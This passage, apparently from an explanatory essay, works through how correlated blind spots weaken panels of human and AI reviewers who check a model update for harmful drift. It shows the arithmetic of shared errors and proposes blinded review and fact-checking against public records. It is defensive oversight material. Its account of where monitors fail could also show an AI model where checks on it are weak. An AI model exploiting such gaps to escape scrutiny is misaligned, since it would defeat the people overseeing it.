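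Outside reviewers can help, but how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose there are three, and each would miss a harmful drift 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. If a shared blind spot accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points and the remaining errors are independent, a panel of three or thirty would miss the drift about 15% of the time.

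Reviewers who are financially independent of the company may still make the same mistakes if they trained at the same laboratory or rely on the same tests. AI judges from different companies may also share mistakes if they learned from similar text. Because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed, chance errors in judging are unlikely to explain Nghiem and colleagues' results, but both models could be making the same mistake.

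The company should look for people and methods likely to go wrong in different ways. It could ask someone who left before the third update to read the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and separately check the model's factual claims against public records. If both checks count against version twenty, the company has good grounds for restoring an older version. If they conflict, it should keep both versions and prefer the course that is easiest to reverse.
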